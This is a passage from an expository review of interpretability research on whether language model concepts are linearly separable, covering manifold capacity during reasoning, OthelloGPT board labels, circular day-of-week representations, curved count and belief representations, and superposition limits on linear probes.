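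Discarding noise would raise a probe's score, as it did at layer 15 of the imaginary model. But a compressed representation could still be curved. Lee and colleagues point out that this explanation does not show why concepts are more often *linear* in the middle layers.

The kind of concept may explain part of the discrepancy. The last-layer arguments concern concepts that change the next word, such as the difference between "king" and "queen". After the full stop in "Paris is in France.", truth has little effect on the next word, so these arguments give no reason to expect the last layer to separate true statements from false ones. If this is right, last-layer probes should do much better when the model is about to answer a question about the concept. This would explain why the last layer can do badly, but not why the middle layers do so well.

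### Separability during a chain of reasoning

Models can solve problems that are too hard for a single pass by writing out intermediate steps, and what is separable then changes from token to token. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked these changes while Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model, evaluated nested expressions of "True" and "False" with 31 operations. The model got 254 of 256 expressions right when it wrote out every step, but 59% when it had to answer immediately. It numbered its steps and used a fixed format, so the researchers could compare activations at the same point in all 256 solutions.

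They used probes and also a measure called *manifold capacity*, which indicates how easily two groups can be separated. It takes three steps to compute:

1. Reverse the sign of every activation in one of the two groups. A hyperplane through the origin separates the original groups exactly when the resulting activations all lie on one side of it.
2. Form the cone of all combinations of these activations with weights of zero or more.
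3. Draw a random Gaussian vector, find the closest point in the cone, and square that point's distance from the origin. The average over many draws is N*, and the capacity is 2/N*.

N* is roughly how many randomly chosen dimensions are enough to separate the groups. A narrow cone gives a small N* and a high capacity. In two dimensions, a cone with an angle of θ radians has N* = 1/2 + θ/π:

| Angle of the cone | Separable? | N* | Capacity |
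|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Yes | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 90° | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 170° | Yes | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Whole plane | No | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Capacity can change a lot while a probe's accuracy stays the same. In the first three rows, capacity falls by about two-thirds, but a probe could still classify every case correctly.

Measuring capacity requires no training, but it requires a baseline because arbitrary groupings also have a capacity. If 256 activations were all orthogonal, N* would be 128 for any labels. This agrees with Cover's theorem, under which a hyperplane through the origin can separate half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions.

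At layer 20, capacity for the result of a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then fell, and rose again by a smaller amount when a later step used the result. Probe accuracy also peaked as the model solved the step, but it stayed above 90% during the next two steps, while capacity dropped to near its random baseline. The rise in capacity began at layers 13 to 15 and reached every layer by the token before the result. Capacity for the old result then fell quickly in the middle layers and more slowly in the early layers.

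Chun and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 14B and, less reliably because that model made more mistakes, in gpt-oss-20b. It also appeared when Ministral had to decide from a short description whether an applicant met conditions on age, income, credit and savings.

They conclude that high probe accuracy means the model has retained a result, while high capacity means the result is ready for use. On this view, the model makes only a few results easy to separate at a time, which leaves room for others. Consistent with this, the activations had an effective dimension of only about 10 throughout the solution.

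The distinction between retained and ready results is less certain than the measurements. Capacity measures how well randomly chosen dimensions separate the groups, but a model's layers use learned weights, much as a probe does. So a later layer with the right weights could use a result even if its capacity is near the baseline.

The first rise in capacity could also reflect the word the model is about to write. At the token just before a result, the same direction separated true from false results for every step, and Chun and colleagues suggest that it represents "True" versus "False". The second rise is harder to explain this way, because capacity for the earlier results still rose when the model was made to hide them by writing asterisks instead of the logic that used them.

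The answer a model mentions next in its reasoning can differ from its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers swapped layer-20 activations between reasoning chains in Qwen3.5 4B. This often changed the answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A probe that reads an answer partway through a chain may therefore predict the next answer the model mentions but not its final answer. The choice of token also matters for harmfulness and refusal, which dominate at different points in a prompt.

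### Wider models

Models also differ in width, the number of entries in each activation. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, compared models of different widths on prompts that describe something pleasant or unpleasant, such as a message from a crush or a friend who doesn't show up. They fitted linear probes to the last token at the last layer and tested them on emotions absent from the training data. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. They conclude that abstract concepts need a large activation space to be linear.

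Their comparison can't isolate the effect of width, because wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, and the models came from different families with different training data. Using only the last layer may also understate separability in the narrow models if it peaks at an earlier layer. Harmfulness is arguably as abstract as emotion, and the harmfulness probes described earlier did very well in twelve small models, whose activations typically have about 900 to 2,000 numbers. Some of that score may come from wording, however.

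A single concept needs only one dimension, so a narrow model has room for any particular one. If width matters, this is more likely because many concepts must share the same space, or because larger models learn abstract concepts better. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, and extra width within that range did not overcome the difficulty of counting: in all four, probes transferred poorly from simple facts to the harder counting tasks. Researchers could separate the effect of width from that of learning by training models that differ only in width on the same data, then comparing each model's best layer.

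## Concepts that a single hyperplane fails to separate

When a linear probe does badly on held-out cases, the model may still represent the concept. The researcher may have labelled the texts for a slightly different concept than the one the model represents. The model may store the concept along a curve, or people may disagree about which texts have it. The activations may also not contain the information, in which case no other probe will do better.

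### The wrong labels for an Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, the board-game model from the first section. The model learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without access to the rules or the board. Small non-linear networks could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly.

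In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the labels "mine" (the current player's pieces) and "yours" (the opponent's) instead of "black" and "white". The table gives accuracy over all squares of the board for the worst and best of eight layers.

| Labels | Probe | Worst layer (%) | Best layer (%) |
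|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Small network | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The two sets of labels describe the same board, but the current player's color changes each turn. Let m be 1 for the current player's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be 1 on odd-numbered turns and −1 on even ones. A piece is black when m·p is 1. If the activations contain only m and p separately, no hyperplane can separate black pieces from white ones, as in the example of negated statements.

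The 75% accuracy that linear probes reached for black and white probably comes from the empty squares. About 46% of the squares are empty, averaged over a 60-move game, so a probe that found all of those and guessed the colour of every piece would score about 73%. A linear probe did identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on these directions. They added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip one piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as an earlier, more complicated method that used a non-linear probe (0.12). *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work even on a one-layer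 version of OthelloGPT.

Colour was therefore a badly chosen concept for a linear probe, although the activations do contain the colour of a piece and do not store it on a curve. Splitting the data can reveal such a mistake. On odd-numbered turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for black would succeed on those turns alone, and a second probe would succeed on even-numbered turns. But a researcher has to think of the right split, which is harder for sarcasm than for a game in which the players take turns.

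### Seven days on a circle

Relabelling does not always reveal a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need at least two dimensions. They grouped similar vectors from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle. By intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that the models used them for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

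A concept that spans two dimensions can sometimes be split into simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a concept *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts. Dog breeds could be parts that never occur together, if each breed had its own direction. The circle of days is irreducible under this definition because its two coordinates occur together, and knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

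A circle still allows many flat boundaries. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a probe's weights point midway between Saturday and Sunday. Each day's score is the cosine of its angle from that direction:

| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | 0.90 |
| Friday, Monday | 0.22 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 |

Any cut-off between 0.22 and 0.90 separates the weekend from the weekdays. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so it can separate a set of days from the rest only if they are consecutive. Such a run can start on any of the seven days and last from one to six days, which gives 42 labellings. Putting all the days on one side or the other adds two more, for a total of 44 of the 128 possible labellings. Cover's formula gives the same total.

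Monday, Wednesday and Friday are not consecutive. The segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday, so these four days have the XOR pattern, and no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

Because the days lie on a curve, a linear probe can separate them in many more ways than if they lay on a straight line. On a line, a single cut-off could separate only the start of the week from the end, which allows only 14 labellings of the seven days. It couldn't pick out Wednesday, which has days on both sides.

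More dimensions further increase the number of separable labellings. If the model also places the days on a second circle, which goes round twice a week, a hyperplane in these four dimensions can separate 114 of the 128 labellings. Each circle allows the label to change two more times over the weekly cycle, so two circles allow four changes. "Monday, Wednesday and Friday" changes six times, so it is still among the 14 failures. A third circle, which goes round three times a week, makes all 128 labellings separable.

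Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and if the average activations for the seven days differ along six independent directions, a hyperplane can separate the averages for any group of days from the rest. A probe for "Monday, Wednesday and Friday" might therefore work on a real model even though it fails in the plane of the circle. Its success in practice depends on whether the averages differ enough along the extra directions to outweigh the noise in new texts.

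### Days in ordinary text

In ordinary text, the surrounding words move a day's activation away from its place on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the last activation in Llama 3.1 8B for 49,678 short web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

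Most of this scatter came from context that shifted the activations for all seven days together. The shift was measured by replacing the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and averaging the seven activations. Subtracting this average reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii.

If the scatter is Gaussian and equal in all directions, the weekend probe, confined to the plane and with its cut-off halfway between 0.22 and 0.90, would misclassify about 23% of Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays. Removing the shift would reduce this to about 2%. A probe given only one version of a text can't compute the shift directly, but one with access to the whole activation might be able to estimate it from other dimensions.

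Gupta and colleagues also dispute that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that early times of day shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, giving a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

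Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. As a prompt moved from "always on Monday" towards an even split between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along its edge, which produced seven spokes rather than a ring. Small changes to an activation also had less effect near the seven days than between them. The team takes this as a sign that only the seven positions are normal states of the model. This evidence is less secure, because they acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a normal state.

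Whether the model has a ring or seven spokes doesn't matter for the 44 labellings, because both put the days in the same order around a centre. The difference would matter for a concept such as "late on Tuesday". A researcher who assumed a continuous ring would look for that concept between Tuesday and Wednesday, where Llama doesn't seem to store it.

### Counts, beliefs and the night sky

A linear probe can also accurately read a quantity that a model represents along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe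 after the first layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show that a model stores a quantity along one direction.

If counts lay along a straight line, a hyperplane could separate high counts from low ones but couldn't separate counts of 40 to 60 from all the rest. The curve makes the second separation possible, just as the circle lets a probe pick out Wednesday. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features in the model that each respond to a limited range of counts. They regard the curve as a compromise between a single dimension, which wouldn't keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, and 150 separate dimensions, which would take up too much room.

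The model then arranges its estimates so that the decision to break the line is linearly separable. In one example, the line has room for 8 more characters. Counting the preceding space, "tin" needs 4 and "aluminum" needs 9. If the model stores the room left, r, and the length of the next word, l, in perpendicular directions, a probe can compute l − r. This gives −4 for "tin" and 1 for "aluminum", so a cut-off at zero separates the word that fits from the one that doesn't. If the model added both quantities along the same direction, a 4-character word with room for 8 would look the same as a 9-character word with room for 3. In the real model, both quantities lie on curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so l − r is a simplification.

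In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a curve for a more abstract quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from such a distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match it. The model's activations lay on one curve as the mean varied and on another as the standard deviation varied. A linear classifier identified which of nine means, from 300 to 700, a list came from, with 87% accuracy at the lowest layer and 99% at layer 15.

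These figures don't imply that one hyperplane can separate each mean from the other eight. The classifier computes nine weighted sums and chooses the highest, so the region for a mean of 500 can have a boundary on each side. Such a classifier could perfectly classify nine groups arranged along a straight line, although no single cut-off could separate a middle group from the rest.

A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means also did worse on pairs further along the curve. The circle of days shows how this can happen, because the direction from Monday to Tuesday is 154 degrees from the direction from Thursday to Friday. A probe trained to score Tuesday above Monday would therefore score Thursday above Friday. Steering along a straight line has a similar problem. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 this way, the model's predictions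 spread much too widely around 500. Following the curve kept them much closer to the intended distribution.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a spherical representation of the sky in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then used linear regression on a few principal components of the activations to predict each object's position in the sky, leaving that object out of the fit. In six of the models, R² reached 65–85%, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at the best layer. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

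A hyperplane cuts a circular cap from a sphere, so it could separate the northern sky from the southern, or the stars near Orion from all the others. It couldn't separate the constellations of the zodiac from the rest, because they form a band around the sky with other constellations on both sides. A linear probe for the zodiac might still succeed by using dimensions other than those for sky position, since texts often name the zodiac constellations together.

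The sphere depends on the prompt. When the prompts asked about an object's age, discoverer or brightness, the signal became weak and no longer appeared among the eight main components. In the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, it was weak even with the original prompts. But that model placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true position when it was asked for coordinates and allowed to reason. The failed probe therefore showed that the positions were hard to read at that point in the prompt, not that the model lacked the information.

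In all these cases the model represents the concept in a curved shape, and a hyperplane can still make many useful distinctions. Lee and colleagues survey further examples, including a spiral that represents numbers in addition problems.

### Storage by magnitude

Small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time into a single running vector, provide a stronger counterexample to linear storage. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored the symbols at different scales instead of in different directions.

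Suppose a network stores two symbols, a and b, each 1 or −1, as the single number a + b/3. There are four possible sequences:

| Stored number | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| −1.33 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.67 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network stores two features, a and b, each equal to −1 or 1, as the single number a + b/3. A cut-off at zero separates the two values of a, but no single cut-off separates those of b, because they alternate along the number line. To recover b, the network has to identify a first and subtract it, which leaves b/3. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

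Researchers tested whether networks use magnitude to store a sequence by trying to replace one symbol in it. In networks with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, replacing a linear subspace for that symbol's position never worked, while changing the vector by an amount scaled to the position worked 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. In networks with vectors of 1,024 numbers, the linear method worked every time. Small networks may therefore use magnitude because they lack room for separate directions. This makes large transformers less likely to store their main concepts this way, although the experiments did not include transformers.

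### Categories with ragged edges

Another problem is that it's often unclear what belongs to an everyday category. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, tested whether a half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane) can capture attributes such as "can fly" or "has fur". Xiong took objects from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and fitted a linear discriminant for each attribute to the last-layer activations for the objects' names.

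The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, F1 was 78–83% for attributes of animals, plants and food, and 70–75% for attributes of events and of mental states and processes. Random directions scored 45–50%. Between the 3- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, scores improved considerably for the two abstract categories but only slightly for the physical ones.

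An F1 of 80% means the attributes were far from perfectly separated, but it doesn't show why. GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled the objects, so some of the errors may be in the labels. The probed model was also given only names, without a sentence to indicate which meaning of "bat" or "crane" was intended. Xiong did not compare the results with a non-linear probe, which could have shown whether the model encoded some attributes in a way that a hyperplane can't separate.

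Xiong proposes that a whole concept, such as "bird", is the overlap of the half-spaces for its attributes. A single hyperplane can fail to separate this overlap from everything else, even if each attribute is perfectly separable. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures "has feathers", the second measures "lays eggs", and birds are the things with both entries positive. A feather pillow at (3, −0.5) and a turtle at (−0.5, 3) are not birds. A sparrow at (1.25, 1.25) lies halfway between them, so any hyperplane that puts the pillow and the turtle on one side puts the sparrow there too. Two probes, one for each attribute, would classify all three correctly.

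Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, define regions using the scores from the model's final step. For a last-layer activation h, each vocabulary token gets a score w·h + b, and the token's *cell* is the set of activations for which its score is the highest. Any two cells are linearly separable because the difference between the two tokens' scores is a linear probe that is positive in one cell and negative in the other.

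A category is then a union of cells, and a hyperplane may not separate two such unions. If the cells for "cat", "corn" and "dog" lay in that order along a line, no hyperplane could separate the animals from the plant. Ma and Wolfinger give an exact condition for when two unions are separable, which can be checked by linear programming.

Their experiment is a looser test, which summarized each cell as a point and trained linear probes to sort the points into categories. The probes made errors on 11% of animals and plants and 18% of words for events and cognition on Microsoft's Phi-2, and on 11% and 21% on Gemma 2 2B. Mixing the categories at random raised the error rate to about 50%. The categories therefore have a strong linear component, but some words fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Because each cell belongs to a token rather than a meaning, ambiguous words would cause such errors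 even if the model separated their meanings perfectly in context.

### Labels that people dispute

Hate speech is a harder case because people disagree about the labels. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the last-layer activations of each sentence, using 100 sentences per group. They then divided the average distance between activations from different groups by the average distance within a group. A ratio of 1 means that texts from different groups are, on average, no further apart than texts from the same group.

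| Groups | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hateful and other election tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Adding an instruction to classify the text as hate speech or not did not restore the separation. Ponde and colleagues also compared how the activations vary within each group. For the tweets, they found a marginal difference in GPT-OSS-20B and no significant difference in BERT.

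A linear probe could still succeed when the ratio is near 1, and the experiment did not include one. In the earlier example of two groups whose means differ in only one of 4,096 entries, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.98, but the ratio of typical distances between and within the groups is only about 1.0005, because nearly all of the distance comes from the other 4,095 entries. The high ratios for the academic topics may also partly reflect differences in style, since the experiment compared textbook definitions with lines from plays.

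Unreliable labels are another possible explanation. The published examples of hateful tweets include "Worship of dictator trump", which many people would call an insult rather than hate speech. If a tenth of the labels in each group were wrong at random, a probe that detected hate speech perfectly would have a measured accuracy and AUROC of only 0.90. Hate speech is thus best described as badly defined in this experiment, and it is unknown whether the model represents some narrower version of it linearly. Researchers could train probes only on tweets that all annotators label the same way, then check whether the disputed tweets have scores near the cut-off.

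### Predicting success before the model reasons

A hyperplane may sometimes fail to separate a concept because the model's representations lack the necessary information. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations between words that occur together less often, such as a company and its chief executive. The models may have learned too little about the rarer pairs.

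Extended reasoning raises the same possibility, because a model may not work out the relevant information until it has written many steps. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. They tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. A mathematics problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers was correct, and a programming problem if at least one of five attempts was correct. The table gives AUROC for both kinds of probe.

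| Task | Reasoning | Problems solved (%) | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Low | 87 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | Medium | 91 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | High | 92 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Programming | Low | 77 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Programming | Medium | 77 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Programming | High | 79 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the third row that, as reasoning increases, the sign of success is still present but becomes less linearly separable. The other rows give this little support. The linear probe did better than the network at every reasoning level in programming and at the medium level in mathematics. Both were also used to predict the share of attempts that would succeed on a separate set of competition problems. At high reasoning, the linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true shares, compared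 with 0.11 for the network's.

The gap of 0.12 in mathematics may also be partly noise. The model failed on only 8% of these problems, so AUROC depends on how the probes ranked a small number of failures. Smaller gaps went in both directions in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model without extended reasoning. The network was ahead by 0.07 when the model gave one answer to each problem, but the linear probe was ahead by 0.08 when the model took the most common of five answers.

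The linear probe's score more likely fell from 0.78 to 0.64 because the end of the prompt contains less information about the outcome. Success depends mostly on how hard the problem looks when the model answers quickly, but when it reasons at length, success also depends on steps it has not yet taken, and it may correct its early mistakes. Consistent with this account, the probes for human difficulty predicted how hard students had found the competition problems about equally well at every level of reasoning (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.84), because that information is already in the question. If the account is right, both linear and non-linear probes should improve when applied partway through the reasoning.

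## Why directions form and how many a layer can hold

Training often gives truth or refusal its own direction in a language model, although nobody designs the model to do this. Some explanations start from the model's final step, a weighted sum, and another starts from how often facts appear in the training data. Even if directions form easily, a layer has only a few thousand dimensions, which limits how many concepts linear probes can read from it.

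### From word pairs to probes and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three things that people mean when they call a concept linear:

- *subspace*: words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ along the same direction
- *measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept
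- *intervention*: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves others alone

They proved that these are connected at the last layer. There the model has an output vector g for every token in its vocabulary, and it gives each token a probability proportional to e^(h·g), where h is the last activation. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

log[P(queen)/P(king)] = h·(g(queen) − g(king)).

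The difference between two output vectors gives the weights of a linear probe. If this difference has the same direction for all male–female pairs, the pairs share one probe direction, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense.

Intervention needs a different vector. Steering from "king" towards "queen" shouldn't also turn English into French. The added vector must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender probe and a dot product of zero with the probe for any concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts *causally separable*. Gender and language (English or French) qualify because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

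The steering vector and the probe usually point in different directions, like the stored "cat" vector and the cat probe in the first section. They coincide only under a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. Training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, because multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix and every activation by the inverse of its transpose changes the cosines but leaves all the probabilities the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the related point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

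Park and colleagues estimate the causal inner product of two vectors x and y as

xᵀC⁻¹y,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening, as in the linear discriminant. It assumes that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its gender reveals nothing about a causally separable concept such as its language. Even then, many inner products satisfy the theorem, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest.

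For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. Adding the gender steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

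The theory applies only to the last layer and to concepts that a pair of single words can express. It is unclear what pair of words would differ only in truthfulness.

### Perpendicular by chance

Park and colleagues also reported that most causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This is weak evidence, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096.

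The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested this objection on Gemma 2B. It used the method from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), a follow-up study that extended the theory to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed much the same perpendicular pattern as real ones. A similar pattern appeared for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and for categories built from untrained output vectors.

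Whitening makes the problem worse because it can make all the output vectors exactly perpendicular in a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. One could then divide the letters a to f into "bleggs" and "rubes", and these invented concepts would pass the test perfectly. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate.

The objection does not affect the evidence that word pairs share a direction. If output vectors were random, "queen" minus "king" would be nearly perpendicular to "woman" minus "man", but in Llama 2 such differences point in similar directions. Chance also doesn't explain why the directions for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were farther from perpendicular than those for unrelated concepts.

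### An argument from training

Park and colleagues' theorems start from word pairs that already share a direction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why training would produce that shared direction. In their idealized model, a list of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token, and the context settles some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to royalty but leaves the gender open.

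Suppose that whenever the context doesn't determine gender, the model gives the same log-odds to every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. Then h·(g(queen) − g(king)) equals h·(g(woman) − g(man)) in all these contexts, so the two differences must match along every direction that the contexts' activations span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't.

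Jiang and colleagues' other argument concerns contexts that do determine gender. If the context requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero. The exponential function never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing h·(g(queen) − g(king)). As in logistic regression on separable data, the vector g(queen) − g(king) turns towards a maximum-margin direction as it grows. That direction depends only on the activations for "female" and "male" contexts, which are the same for every word pair, so all the male–female differences end up parallel.

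The proof covers a simplified part of training in which the activations stay fixed. A second theorem allows the activations to change but assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long. The idealized model also needs a separate token for every combination of concepts. With 15 concepts, that means 32,768 tokens, about the size of Llama 2's vocabulary.

Simulations suggest that the result doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. In small models with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, and the representations stayed linear when Jiang and colleagues left out some of the combinations. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages was more similar to the directions for related word pairs than to those for unrelated ones, although the cosines were far lower than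 in the simulations.

Since this argument also concerns the last layer, it can't explain why probes usually work best in the middle layers.

### Facts that often appear together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did study middle layers. They examined factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a matrix W and a vector c such that

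h ≈ Ws + c,

where s is the activation at the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and h is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used this map to edit the subject's activation and recorded how often the model named the intended new object, such as "guitar". They call this share *causality*.

A linear relation is a map between vectors, not a boundary between two groups, but the two ideas are connected. If a probe with weights w separates trumpeters from guitarists in the final activation, then

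w·h ≈ w·(Ws + c) = (Wᵀw)·s + w·c,

which is a linear probe on the earlier activation. Wherever the map is accurate, a concept that is separable at the end is thus also separable at the subject.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. Causality correlated more strongly with this count (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

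A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

These results are correlations, and they cover only 24 relations. Common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how uniformly people phrase them. A stronger test would train models on data where researchers set each fact's frequency at random. It is also unclear what to count for a concept like harmfulness, which has no subject and object.

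### Storage vectors and probe vectors

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but a model probably needs to represent many more concepts than that. *Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. It works only if each text expresses few of the concepts.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many concepts a layer can hold, using the distinction between storage and probe vectors from the first section. Suppose a model stores one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and a text expresses them at strengths 2 and 3. Using the storage vectors as probes would give 3.8 and 4.2, because each also picks up the other concept. The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover the exact strengths.

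These probes have a length of 1.25, compared with 1 for the storage vectors, so they also amplify random noise by a quarter. The more two storage vectors overlap, the longer the exact probes become.

Concepts can be read exactly even when their storage vectors overlap heavily. For example, let u, v and one vector cᵢ per concept all be perpendicular unit vectors. If concept i is stored along cᵢ + 3u and read with the probe cᵢ + 3v, every reading is exact, yet any two storage vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe. Garg and colleagues use a construction like this to show that accurate reading depends on the overlap between each probe and the *other* concepts' storage vectors. They also prove that such arrangements cannot occur if all the vectors have a length close to 1.

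### The price of reading linearly

If a layer has more concepts than dimensions, linear probes cannot read all of them exactly, so some interference is inevitable. If the decoder may be non-linear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, where m is the number of concepts and k is the largest number active in any one text. This is a classical result from *compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements. The decoder finds the combination of concepts that reproduces the activation with the smallest total strength.

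Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need many more dimensions. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The table gives the values of both expressions for a million concepts, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

| Active concepts, k | Non-linear decoding | Linear, necessary | Linear, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
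| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,440 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

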